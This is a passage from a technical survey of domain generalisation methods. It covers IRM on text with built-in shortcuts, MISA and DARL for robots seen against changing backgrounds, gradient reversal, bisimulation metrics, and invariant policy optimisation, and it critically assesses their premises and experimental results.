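Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) write in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* that researchers still debate whether IRM is useful in practice for classifying text. In the earlier work on text that they review, IRM had no consistent advantage on naturally occurring domains, such as genres of writing. It did better when researchers had built the domains so that a known bias was stronger in some than in others. Their own experiments also use domains built this way.

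They used three datasets: book reviews to sort into helpful and unhelpful, news articles to sort by topic, and film descriptions to sort by genre. They created a shortcut in each dataset in three ways. In the first version, they inserted a particular word according to the label. In the second, a hidden variable influenced both the label and an inserted feature. In the third, they left the texts unchanged but selected them so that an existing feature usually went with the label. In the first and third versions, the shortcut agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and never in the test domain.

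IRM was more accurate than ERM in the test domain in all nine combinations, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points. On film descriptions with an inserted word, for example, ERM's accuracy was 14.7% and IRM's was 72.8%. On new texts from the training domains, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM. Whether the shortcut's strength varied between training domains mattered more than how the shortcut arose. Without this variation, IRM had no way to identify the shortcut and did no better than ERM. A small variation was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and its accuracy tended to rise as the variation grew.

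These results are much better for IRM than those from DomainBed, but they come from conditions that suit it. The experimenters varied the shortcut, which satisfies premise 2 and the weaker form of premise 3. They kept the relation between the rest of the text and the label stable, which satisfies premise 1. They also made premise 4 easier to satisfy by giving both methods a fixed, pretrained language model as the encoder and training only a linear classifier on top, so neither method could learn the kind of encoder that Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed. Grunenwald and colleagues did not test networks trained in full, which they say may behave differently.

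Some experiments used less artificial shortcuts. In one, the task was to tell a mostly male profession from a mostly female one using short biographies. The person's gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and never in the test domain. Over ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. The improvement was larger for professions with similar biographies, such as physician and nurse, mainly because ERM relied more on gender when the biographies contained fewer other cues.

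The last experiment inserted actors' names into film reviews, with Morgan Freeman usually in positive reviews and Adam Sandler usually in negative ones. The pretrained model may already associate these names with certain kinds of film, so they are harder to separate from the content of the review than an arbitrary word. With a strong penalty, IRM reduced the gap in accuracy between helpful and misleading names from about 30 points to about 6, but its overall test accuracy was 70.4%, below ERM's 73.9%. With a penalty a tenth as strong, IRM reached 74.5%, slightly above ERM, but the names still influenced its answers considerably.

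## Changing backgrounds in simulated control: MISA and DARL

An agent's representation, unlike a classifier's, has to contain whatever influences the agent's future rewards. Two methods apply the domain generalisation argument to this harder problem, training simulated robots in a few domains and testing them in others. Zhang and colleagues proposed the first, MISA (model-irrelevance state abstraction), together with their multi-domain version of the block MDP. The second, DARL (domain adversarial reinforcement learning), followed in 2021. Most of the tests change only what the camera shows, as repainting the wall behind the robot arm would.

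### When two observations count as the same

A state abstraction is a rule that treats several states as one. For the robot arm, a good abstraction would merge all pictures that show the mug in the same place, whatever the colour of the wall. Bisimulation is a precise condition for when such merging is safe. States $s_1$ and $s_2$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$,

$$R(s_1,a)=R(s_2,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(G\mid s_1,a)=P(G\mid s_2,a)\ \text{ for every group } G \text{ of bisimilar states.}$$

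The first condition requires equal expected rewards now. The second requires equal chances of moving into each group, so that later rewards are equal too. A red picture and a blue picture of a mug on the left meet both conditions. A full mug and an empty one may fail the second, even if neither earns a reward yet, because the same quick movement could spill the full one, and the spill would lose a reward later.

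A model-irrelevance abstraction, which gives MISA its name, merges only bisimilar states. The original definition compared states within one task. Zhang and colleagues extend it to several domains by treating them as one large task in which no action leads from one domain to another. In a block MDP, an encoder that recovers the hidden state is a model-irrelevance abstraction for every domain at once.

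### Causes of later rewards

Zhang and colleagues start with the case where the observation is a list of variables, not an image. Some variables determine the reward directly. Others influence it only through their effect on the first group, perhaps several steps later. Both groups are ancestors of the reward.

The cart-pole task shows why an agent needs all the ancestors. A cart moves along a track to balance a hinged pole, and the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. An upright pole at rest and an upright pole that is falling earn the same reward now but need different pushes, so predicting the return also requires the velocities of the cart and the pole. An abstraction that kept only the direct causes of the reward would merge the two situations and violate the second condition for bisimulation.

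The simplest version of MISA finds the ancestors by applying invariant causal prediction repeatedly. It first looks for the variables that predict the reward in the same way in every domain, then for the variables that predict each of those, and so on until it finds nothing new. Each search can make a mistake, so the permitted error rate in each one is $\alpha/n$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted rate overall and $n$ is the number of variables. Like invariant causal prediction, this version is restricted to linear relations and requires exponential computation.

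The search also needs premise 2, because it cannot rule out an irrelevant variable that never changed in training. The theorem that guarantees the discovery of all the causes also requires training domains with interventions on the causes themselves. But an intervention such as fixing the angle of a robot's joint changes the dynamics, so that domain no longer belongs to the same block MDP. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* suggests using such domains only to identify the relevant variables, then training the agent on domains that do belong. Another option is to intervene on every irrelevant variable and keep the largest set of variables that still gives invariant predictions. Starting the joint at different angles would not change the dynamics, but each episode would then supply only one transition from the chosen angle.

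### Splitting an image in two

The main version of MISA has to learn to separate relevant from irrelevant information, because an image doesn't list them as separate variables. A shared encoder $\phi$ should extract the hidden state from images in any domain, while a separate encoder $\psi_i$ for each training domain $i$ extracts everything else. A shared dynamics model $f_s$ predicts how the output of $\phi$ will change after an action, and a domain-specific model $f_{\eta,i}$ does the same for the output of $\psi_i$. A decoder $g$ combines the two predictions to generate the next image.

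With $x_i$ for an image from domain $i$, $a$ for the action and $x_i'$ for the next image, the prediction loss is

$$J_D=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g\big(f_s(a,\phi(x_i)),\,f_{\eta,i}(a,\psi_i(x_i))\big)-x_i'\big)^2\Big].$$

The decoder keeps the representation tied to the images. Without it, an encoder that gave the same output for every image would make the next representation trivial to predict. A second loss makes the shared part useful for the task, by requiring a model $\hat R$ to predict the reward $r_i'$ from it:

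$$J_R=\sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat R(\phi(x_i),a,\phi(x_i'))-r_i'\big)^2\Big].$$

These two losses permit the intended division but do not enforce it. The decoder could receive the wall colour from either encoder and draw the same picture. MISA therefore adds a classifier $C$, which receives only $\phi(x)$ and learns to identify the domain. Training rewards the shared encoder when the classifier is uncertain, as measured by the entropy $H$ of its output. Entropy is highest when the classifier gives every training domain the same probability. The full loss is

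$$J_{\text{ALL}}=J_D+\alpha_R J_R-\alpha_C H(C(\phi)),$$

where $\alpha_R$ and $\alpha_C$ set the weights of the last two terms. Training alternates between collecting data in each domain, updating each domain's own models on its own data, updating the shared models on all the data, and updating the classifier.

MISA's entropy term addresses premise 4 by favouring the invariant solution over others that predict equally well. The term is a form of alignment, so it relies on the strict form of premise 3.

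Zhang and colleagues also bound the error of a learned dynamics model in a new domain. Suppose the model's error in the training domain is below $\delta$, and $L$ limits how fast the true dynamics can vary as the representation changes. Then

$$\text{error in the new domain}\ \le\ \delta+2L\,W_1,$$

where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' distributions of representations, roughly how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. For example, a training error of 0.01, with $L=2$ and a distance of 0.1, gives a bound of 0.41, nearly all of it due to the distance. An encoder that discards the background reduces the distance, but the distance also grows if the policy visits different hidden states in the two domains.

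A second result limits the error in the predicted return:

$$\big|Q^\pi(x,a)-\bar Q^\pi(\phi(x),a)\big|\ \le\ \frac{J_R^\infty+\gamma L J_D^\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $Q^\pi$ is the true expected return after taking action $a$, $\bar Q^\pi$ is the return according to the learned model, and $J_R^\infty$ and $J_D^\infty$ are the model's largest errors in predicting rewards and dynamics. Zhang and colleagues argue that how well such a model can be learned depends on the total number of training examples, not on the number of domains, which would be a great advantage with only two or three domains. But the largest errors are taken over all observations, including those from new domains, and more examples from the training domains can't measure errors that occur only in new domains.

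### Four tests of MISA

| Test | What differs between domains | What the learner does | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three variables | Noise in training; an irrelevant variable at test | Makes predictions with a linear model | Variables |
| Cheetah, backgrounds | Background colour | Predicts the effects of actions | Images |
| Cheetah, cameras | Camera angle | Copies an expert's actions | Images |
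| Cart-pole | Scale of a distractor | Learns a policy by reinforcement learning | State vector |

In the three-variable test, $x_1$ and $x_2$ drift at random, and $x_3$ is a noisy copy of $x_2$ from one step earlier that influences nothing. Using three training domains, MISA correctly kept only $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the error of a linear model that used those two did not increase when the experimenters set $x_3$ to new values. A model fitted to all three variables gave $x_3$ some weight, so its error grew without limit as they raised $x_3$. For example, a weight of 0.01 shifts a prediction by 10 when $x_3$ is 1,000.

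The next test used Cheetah Run, in which a simulated robot has to run. It comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control tasks. Zhang and colleagues drew two background colours at random for training and two more for testing, then measured the error of the learned dynamics model in the test domains. MISA trained on both backgrounds had a lower error than MISA trained on one, which had no evidence about what was irrelevant. It also had a lower error than a single model trained on the pooled data, although that model did benefit from seeing two colours. Invariant risk minimisation began with a much larger error that fell very slowly, and it was difficult to tune. The comparison with pooled training supports the method as a whole, but does not separate the effect of the classifier from the effect of the per-domain models.

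The camera test was harder because a new angle changes the robot's appearance as well as the background. Zhang and colleagues had an expert policy control the Cheetah from its joint readings, then rendered the runs from two camera angles for training and a third for testing. MISA's error in predicting the expert's actions from the third angle rose during training, but much more slowly than the error of networks trained without MISA on one angle or both. Because the expert never used the camera, the angle could not affect which hidden states it visited, which helped satisfy premise 3.

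Only the cart-pole test involved reinforcement learning from start to finish, and it used state vectors instead of images. The cart has to swing the pole upright before balancing it. Zhang and colleagues added two numbers to the observation: a label for the domain, and a distractor equal to one of the true state variables multiplied by a constant. The constant was 1 in one training domain, 2 in the other and 3 in the test domain. They added a little noise to the true state but not to the distractor, so during training an agent could divide the distractor by the domain's constant and get a more accurate value than the noisy variable gave. This shortcut fails in the test domain, where both the label and the constant are new.

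The agent learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The gap in return between training and test domains was much smaller with MISA than with SAC on pooled data or SAC with the invariant risk minimisation penalty. Ordinary SAC failed to generalise even without the added noise. These results cover images and reinforcement learning separately, but not reinforcement learning from images, which the argument is meant for.

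### Gradient reversal

DARL was tested on that case. It is trained with gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) introduced for image classification in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. Their network has an encoder whose output goes to both a label predictor and a domain classifier. The encoder is trained to help the label predictor while making the domain classifier's task as hard as possible.

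Networks usually learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the loss and computes a gradient for each parameter, showing how a small change in it would affect the loss. Training then moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss. Gradient reversal changes one step of this:

1. The encoder turns an image into a representation.
2. The representation passes unchanged through a reversal layer to the domain classifier, which predicts the domain.
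3. Backpropagation updates the classifier in the usual way, so it becomes better at identifying the domain.
4. When the gradient passes back through the reversal layer, the layer multiplies it by $-\lambda$.
5. The encoder receives the reversed gradient and changes in the direction that makes the classifier worse.

Write $\theta_f$ for the encoder's parameters, $L_y$ for the label loss, $L_d$ for the domain loss and $\mu$ for the size of each step. The encoder's update is then

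$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right).$$

Suppose one number in the representation is $k$ times the redness of the wall. A larger $k$ would help the classifier tell the red room from the blue one, so an ordinary update would raise $k$. The reversed update lowers $k$, which makes the rooms harder for the classifier to tell apart. If redness also helped predict the label, the gradient from label prediction would oppose the reversed gradient, and $\lambda$ would determine which had the larger effect on $k$.

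The classifier is unreliable early in training, so Ganin and Lempitsky raise $\lambda$ gradually from 0 to 1:

$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+\exp(-10p)}-1,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The weight reaches about 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a longer treatment of the method, describes the layer as simply changing the gradient's sign, with $\lambda$ as a weight on the domain loss.

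Ganin and Lempitsky designed their method for domain adaptation, so they could train their domain classifier on both labelled training images and unlabelled images from the test domain. In one experiment, they trained a network on plain handwritten digits and tested it on similar digits blended into colour photographs. Accuracy rose from 57.5% without adaptation to 81.5% with it, compared with 98.9% for a network trained on labelled images from the test domain. For a network trained on photographs of house numbers and tested on plain digits, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 71.1%. The method failed in the opposite direction, from plain digits to house numbers. Ganin and Lempitsky think the two directions differ because house numbers are more varied, so a network trained on them already produces similar features for both kinds of image.

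These successes are only indirect evidence for domain generalisation. In adaptation, training makes the test domain's representations resemble those of the other domains. In the zero-shot case, training can align only the training domains with each other, and the encoder has to treat an unseen background the same way.

### Four backgrounds and a moving video

*Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, by Bonnie Li and colleagues, adds gradient reversal to SAC. This algorithm trains a critic, which estimates the expected return after an action, and a policy, which favours actions the critic rates highly. In DARL, the critic and the domain classifier train the encoder together, with the loss

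$$L=L_Q+\beta L_D.$$

Here $L_Q$ is the critic's error, $L_D$ is the classifier's error in identifying the background, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Both terms have a plus sign because the reversal layer changes the sign for the encoder only. The policy uses the encoder's 50-number output, but training the policy does not update the encoder. The weight $\lambda$ follows the same schedule as before, with $p$ reaching 1 after a million steps in the simulator.

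Li and colleagues trained agents on four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Each agent trained on four still backgrounds and was tested on two others with different colours and line shapes. The robot, its dynamics and its rewards stayed the same. They mainly compared DARL against SAC with random image cropping, which DARL builds on, and DrQ, which averages its value estimates over randomly altered images. DARL earned more reward than either method in the test domains on all four tasks, and in some cases it did better in the training domains too. Each result is an average over three training runs, which is few for reinforcement learning, where results vary a good deal between runs, but the agreement across four tasks makes the finding more convincing.

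To see whether the encoder had discarded the background, Li and colleagues plotted the representations with t-SNE, a method that draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions. SAC's representations differed between backgrounds, while DARL's overlapped, including those from the test backgrounds.

They then ran the same policies, without further training, in front of six moving backgrounds: one of coloured balls bouncing around the frame and five natural videos, including one of cars driving. This was a harder test of premise 2 because the training backgrounds were still, and each observation consisted of three successive frames, in which motion is visible. DARL's returns fell less than SAC's and varied less from video to video.

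Performance generally declined as the test domain's representations moved further from those of the training domains. On Cheetah Run, SAC's return fell by 74.1% in the domain furthest from training, and DARL's fell by 23.5%. The furthest domain was identified separately for each method, so the two figures may come from different videos. DARL's loss of almost a quarter means that the background still affected its policy. Li and colleagues also measured how different the videos looked by applying t-SNE to the raw frames and taking distances in the resulting plot. These distances are only a rough guide, because t-SNE preserves which points are close together better than how far apart distant groups are.

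Li and colleagues also replaced gradient reversal with a loss that trains the encoder until the classifier gives every background equal probability, which is close to MISA's entropy term. This is in principle a better definition of invariance, because reversal trains the encoder to make the classifier wrong, and a classifier that always confuses red with blue still has information about the colour. However, reversal did slightly better in the test domains and varied less between runs. It was also faster, taking 23.4 seconds per training episode, compared with 30.3 for the equal-probability loss and 20.4 for SAC alone.

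### When the classifier fails but the information remains

A domain classifier may perform at chance level only because it could not keep up with a constantly changing encoder, even though the representation still contains information about the domain. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, which applies gradient reversal to vision-language-action models. These networks control a robot using camera images and a written instruction, and they learn by copying demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

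In one experiment, a simulated robot learned two tasks, each filmed from a different viewpoint. The model could ignore the instruction and infer the task from the camera angle. Gerigk and colleagues therefore trained the visual part of the network against a classifier that predicted the task from the images. They then tested the model with the viewpoints swapped, so the camera angle indicated the wrong task.

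| Model | Training | Success, viewpoints swapped (%) | Followed the viewpoint (%) | Success, familiar viewpoints (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | Ordinary | 0 | 99 | 70 |
| π0 | With reversal | 48 | 0 | 69 |
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 0 | 100 | 66 |
| π0.5 | With reversal | 28 | 28 | 45 |

For π0, reversal removed the shortcut with almost no loss in performance. For π0.5, it worked in two training runs out of three, and in the third the model still followed the viewpoint about 90% of the time. Even where reversal worked and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance or below during training, simple linear classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the visual representation. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the representation changed constantly during training, which made the viewpoint an unreliable guide, so the model learned to rely on the instruction instead.

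The models could rely on the instruction, which stated the task in words. DARL's agents act only from images, so they must get both the relevant and the irrelevant information from the same pictures. The strength of the reversal needed separate tuning for each model, with weights from 0.5 to 12 on these two tasks. Gerigk and colleagues chose the weights partly by success with the viewpoints swapped, so the choice used information about the test domain, as with invariant risk minimisation on coloured digits. Their finding also limits what can be concluded about DARL's encoder from its overlapping plots. The returns in new domains are more direct evidence, since they measure whether the background changes what the agent does.

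### Bisimulation with a single background

Another group of methods tries to remove the background without domain labels. They turn bisimulation into a distance between observations, then train the encoder so that distances between representations match it. Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, write the general form as

$$d(x,y)=w_r\,\Delta_r(x,y)+w_p\,\Delta_p(x,y).$$

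Here $\Delta_r$ is the difference in immediate reward, $\Delta_p$ is the difference between the distributions of next observations, measured using $d$ itself, and $w_r$ and $w_p$ are weights. The exact bisimulation distance between two pictures of the same hidden state is zero whatever their backgrounds, so an encoder that reproduced this distance perfectly would ignore the background.

The exact distance compares the consequences of every action, which is hard to compute for images. Practical methods usually compare only the consequences of the current policy, which removes the guarantee. For example, if two actions are equally good, an optimal policy could choose between them based on the colour of the wall. The same hidden state would then lead to different next states in the red and blue rooms, and the distance between the two pictures could be greater than zero.

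Luo and colleagues compared five such methods with SAC and with DeepMDP, which trains its encoder to predict rewards and its own next representation. On 14 image-based control tasks, SAC and DeepMDP were highly competitive, while DBC, a commonly used bisimulation method, did worst overall. Li and colleagues had also failed to get good results from DBC on some of their tasks. When Luo and colleagues trained encoders separately from the agent on six tasks without images, adding a bisimulation loss to self-prediction generally did not help the encoder filter out noise.

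All seven methods struggled when agents were trained in front of one still image and tested in front of another. They did better with video, which Luo and colleagues attribute to its variation over time. This fits premise 2, because a still image gives a learner no evidence about what would happen if the background changed, whereas a video supplies many backgrounds within one domain. Even with a mathematically exact definition of irrelevance, a learner still needs this evidence.

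More recent methods create the variation themselves. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) trains an encoder on some pairs that show the same stretch of robot footage with a different viewpoint, appearance, camera or image quality, and on others that show different stretches under the same conditions. Because the same events appear under both sets of conditions, the conditions don't predict the events, as premise 3 requires. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) keeps MISA's division into relevant and irrelevant parts, but creates its second domain by altering images from the first. Its policy receives only the relevant part.

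### What stays the same in every domain

Zhang and colleagues warn that the problem can be arbitrarily hard when domains have no images in common. Taken literally, this applies to their own background test, because no image with a red background is identical to one with a blue background. But the domains do share the part of the image that shows the robot, which looks the same in front of either colour. The encoder can process those pixels the same way in both domains and ignore the rest.

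The camera test has less of this shared structure. A leg seen from a new angle occupies different pixels and has a different outline, so an encoder can't recover the hidden state just by ignoring part of the image. That may be why MISA's error rose at the third angle. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* says that an encoder that discards domain-specific information in training should also discard it in new domains, but that this is harder to guarantee for images than for lists of variables.

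The experiments also favour the argument because the task, dynamics and rewards are the same in all domains in every test of MISA and DARL on a simulated robot. The background in these simulators is only a picture behind the robot, so it cannot change how the robot moves or what reward it receives. Premise 1 therefore holds by design, and premise 2 is easier to meet because the feature that changes at test also varied in training. The main exception is DARL's moving backgrounds, which introduce a kind of variation absent from training.

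Changing the friction of the ground, unlike changing the background, affects how the robot's state evolves and therefore its later rewards. Zhang and colleagues note that invariant causal prediction would still find the right variables if the domains differed in the ancestors of the reward. But those variables would no longer form a model-irrelevance abstraction across the domains, because the same state and action could lead to different results. An agent whose representation contained no irrelevant detail could then still choose the wrong action, for example by pushing off as hard on ice as on rubber.

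## Coloured keys and stiff doors: invariant policy optimisation

MISA learns how the world responds to each action, and that response differs between ice and rubber. An agent might avoid this difficulty by learning only which actions succeed, provided the same ones succeed in every domain. *Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) takes this approach by adapting invariant risk minimisation to reinforcement learning. In one of its tasks, a robot in a grid world must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The key is red in one training domain and green in the other. Its colour doesn't affect the best route, so a policy that ignores colour should also work with a grey key.

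### One policy for every domain

Invariant policy optimisation, or IPO, replaces the loss in invariant risk minimisation with the expected return. With $\phi$ for the encoder, $\pi$ for the policy that acts on its output and $R^d$ for the expected return in domain $d$, the problem is

$$\max_{\phi,\,\pi}\ \sum_{d} R^d(\pi\circ\phi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \pi\in\arg\max_{\bar\pi} R^d(\bar\pi\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training domain } d.$$

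The same policy must be optimal in each training domain, given the encoder's output. In Sonar and colleagues' version of premise 1, the training domains must differ only in ways that don't change the optimal actions. This is less strict than a block MDP because it allows the dynamics to differ.

They solve the problem as a game, as Ahuja and colleagues did for classifiers. Each of the $n$ training domains has its own policy $\pi^d$, but the agent always acts on the average:

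$$\pi^{\text{av}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\pi^d.$$

In the key task, each policy gives every action a score, and IPO averages the scores before turning them into probabilities. One round of training with red and green keys goes as follows:

1. If the encoder is trainable, adjust it to raise the averaged policy's total return. Otherwise leave it alone.
2. Run the averaged policy in the red-key domain. Update the red policy to raise the return there, without changing the green policy.
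3. Recompute the average.
4. Run the new average in the green-key domain and update the green policy in the same way.
5. Recompute the average again, and repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times.

The updates use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Because the average controls the robot, each update has to allow for the other policy's influence. Suppose the red policy, which never trains on green keys, gives "turn left" a score of 3 when the robot meets a green key, and the average score for going forward is 1. If turning left is a mistake, the green policy has to lower its score for turning left below −1, so that the average for turning left falls below 1 and the robot goes forward.

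Sonar and colleagues carry over the earlier proof that the game's equilibria correspond to invariant policies. The proof does not guarantee that alternating updates will reach an equilibrium.

### Why the encoder could stay fixed

In the key and door experiments, Sonar and colleagues set the encoder $\phi$ to the identity instead of training it, so the policy received the raw observation. They did this because any policy that acts on a colour-free representation has an equivalent that receives the colour and ignores it. An invariant policy is therefore still available, but the policy network has to learn to ignore the colour itself.

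They also cite a theorem by Ahuja and colleagues that fixing the encoder in this way loses none of the invariant predictors. But the theorem compares the identity only with invertible encoders, and an encoder that discards colour is not invertible. Leaving out such encoders matters for the coloured digits, where a classifier that receives colour can improve on one that uses only shape, but not for the keys, because knowing the colour cannot improve on the best route that ignores colour.

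A more serious problem is that a policy can also satisfy the constraint with one set of optimal moves for red keys and another for green ones. Such a policy might do anything with a grey key. With the coloured digits, both colours appeared in both domains, but their relation to the label differed between domains. Here each colour appears in only one domain, so nothing in the objective favours ignoring colour, and whether premise 4 holds depends on the training process.

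### Linear control with distractors

The first experiment used a simple control problem in which the state and the action each consist of 20 numbers. The state changes by $s_{t+1}=As_t+Ba_t$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, and the policy has to keep it near zero without large actions. The observation has two parts:

$$o_t=\begin{bmatrix}W_c\,s_t\\ W_d\,s_t\end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix $W_c$ is the same in every domain, while $W_d$, which produces the distractors, is different in each. In any one domain the distractors reveal the whole state, so they are not noise and the strict form of premise 3 fails. The weaker form holds because the way they encode the state changes between domains.

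The policy is linear, $a_t=Ko_t$. Sonar and colleagues compared IPO with ordinary gradient descent on the total cost, and with an "overparameterised" baseline in which $K$ is the product of two matrices that together have many more entries than $K$. This baseline can represent the same policies, but earlier work had found that training it tends to produce policies that depend less on the distractors. An oracle that receives the true state has a cost of 32.1. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the cost over ten runs in a new domain with 1,000 distractors.

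| Training domains | Gradient descent | Overparameterised | IPO, fixed encoder | IPO, trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 ± 5.4 | 86.2 ± 3.0 | 78.8 ± 3.5 | 71.3 ± 2.1 |
| 3 | 90.0 ± 9.2 | 75.3 ± 4.4 | 64.8 ± 2.3 | 62.7 ± 2.4 |
| 4 | 82.6 ± 4.3 | 69.4 ± 1.8 | 57.7 ± 1.0 | 57.8 ± 1.0 |
| 5 | 78.6 ± 5.4 | 64.5 ± 1.9 | 52.3 ± 1.8 | 53.9 ± 1.1 |
| 10 | 68.8 ± 3.9 | 51.4 ± 1.0 | 43.2 ± 1.1 | 45.3 ± 0.45 |

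Both versions of IPO beat both baselines by more than the spread between runs, whatever the number of domains. But the best cost with ten domains is 35% above the oracle's, and IPO did worse than the overparameterised baseline when there were only 100 distractors and five training domains. In that case, IPO's costs were 42.5 with a fixed encoder and 38.5 with a trained encoder, against 36.3 for the baseline.

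The invariance constraint cannot explain IPO's advantage by itself. Each row of $K$ has 1,020 parameters, and matching the ideal response in one domain imposes 20 equations on them. Ten domains impose only 200 equations, so many policies are perfect in all ten, including some that use the distractors. In general, 51 domains would be needed to make the distractor-free policy the only solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same difficulty in classification, where invariant risk minimisation needs more domains than there are misleading features.

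Something about the training must therefore favour policies that use the distractors less. It could be the game, the averaging of several policies, or the learning rate, which was half as large for IPO as for the baselines in all three experiments. Testing an average of policies trained on pooled data at the lower rate would have helped to separate these explanations, but Sonar and colleagues did not do this.

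### Grey keys and stiffer hinges

In the grid world, the robot sees a 5 × 5 block of cells, with whole numbers for the type, colour and state of the object in each. Red is 0 and green is 1, but the test colour, grey, is 5, well outside the training range. A successful robot earns $1-0.9t/250$, where $t$ is the number of steps it took. Training used 48 layouts, half with red keys and half with green.

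PPO trained on the pooled data and IPO both averaged a reward of 0.94 in the training domains, which corresponds to about 17 steps. With grey keys, PPO averaged 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.12 over ten runs, and IPO averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The gain of 0.05 is smaller than PPO's standard deviation and only slightly larger than the gain's standard error of about 0.04. IPO's greater consistency across runs is clearer than its gain in average reward.

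In the last experiment, a simulated robot with a hook for a hand had to open doors. The hinges had no friction in one training domain and a friction of 0.1 in the other. The doors' size, mass and position varied at random in both. The test hinges had at least eleven times the higher training friction. The success rates are averages over five runs.

| Hinge friction | PPO (%) | IPO (%) | Difference (points) |
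|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 96.6 ± 2.1 | 99.0 ± 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | 94.0 ± 3.6 | 96.0 ± 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 | 89.8 ± 8.1 | 93.8 ± 5.9 | 4.0 |
| 1.4 | 83.4 ± 12.0 | 87.4 ± 9.8 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 78.2 ± 13.7 | 81.0 ± 12.6 | 2.8 |

Only the gain at a friction of 1.1 exceeds the spread between runs, and only slightly. IPO is ahead in all five rows, but the rows test the same trained policies, so this is weaker evidence than five independent wins.

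The way the robots opened the doors is more informative. IPO learned to hook the handle in all five runs. PPO did so in one, pulled with the outside of the hook in three, and mixed the two in the fifth. Pulling with the outside of the hook works when the hinge moves freely but is less reliable when the hinge is stiff. With only five runs per method, this suggests but does not establish that IPO favours ways of opening the door that work in both domains.

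In all three experiments, the policies receive lists of numbers in which position, colour and object type are already separate, rather than camera images. The experiments therefore show little about whether IPO could extract the same information from pixels.

### When the best action depends on the domain

The doors differ from the keys in that friction changes what happens when the robot pulls. The best torques at frictions of 0 and 0.1 probably differ, so the condition that optimal actions stay the same may hold only approximately. The task still suits IPO because hooking the handle works well at every friction tested.

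Many tasks have no such method. Suppose the robot arm has to slide a mug exactly 20 cm. A push of strength $a$ moves the mug $20a$ cm on a smooth table and $10a$ cm on a rough one, so the best push is 1 on the smooth table and 2 on the rough one.

| Policy | Push | Smooth table | Rough table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the table | 1 or 2 | On target | On target |
| Single push with the lowest average squared error | 1.2 | 4 cm too far | 8 cm short |
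| Single push with the smallest worst error | 1.33 | 6.7 cm too far | 6.7 cm short |

If the tables look different, a policy that pushes at 1 on the smooth table and 2 on the rough one is optimal in both domains. It satisfies IPO's constraint as long as the encoder keeps the table's appearance. Alignment would tend to make the encoder discard the appearance, because it identifies the domain, and the arm would then have to use the same push on both tables.

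If the tables look the same, no policy that acts on the current picture alone is optimal on both, and the game has no equilibrium. Suppose both domains' policies start with a push of 1. The rough-table policy moves to 3, which brings the average to 2. The smooth-table policy then moves to −1, which brings the average back to 1, the rough-table policy moves to 5, and so on. The two policies keep moving apart while the average alternates between 1 and 2, so the arm's final behaviour depends on when training stops.

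Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies*, worked out how large the loss can be. They use "context" for whatever defines the domain, such as friction or mass. In their theorem the context is the location of a goal, and the agent starts between $N$ possible goals that are at least $d$ steps apart. For some arrangements of the goals, a deterministic policy that ignores the context can achieve at most this fraction of the best average value:

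$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{Nd}}{1-\gamma^{d}}.$$

With two goals 100 steps apart and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 68%, and it falls towards 50% as the distance grows. But if the goals overlap, one policy can go straight to the shared area and do nearly as well as a policy that is given the active goal, however many goals there are. The door task resembles the case with overlapping goals.

Beukman and colleagues also tested a case in which a change in dynamics reverses the best action. The agent had to keep a number near zero, and the effect of its action was multiplied by a context $c$. Training used $c=-5,-1,1$ and $5$, so the same action moved the number in opposite directions in different domains. A policy without access to $c$ generalised badly to new values of $c$, while policies that received it did much better. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*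 (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives an even simpler case, where the action and the context are each 0 or 1 and the reward is 1 only if they differ. If the two contexts are equally common, every policy that ignores the context averages a reward of 0.5.

### What to keep and what to discard

A domain-specific feature can mislead, so discarding domain information is not always the mistake that the two tables suggest. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) studied this trade-off for single-step decisions. Invariance matters only when the policy can't observe everything relevant to the reward; otherwise, training on pooled data is optimal.

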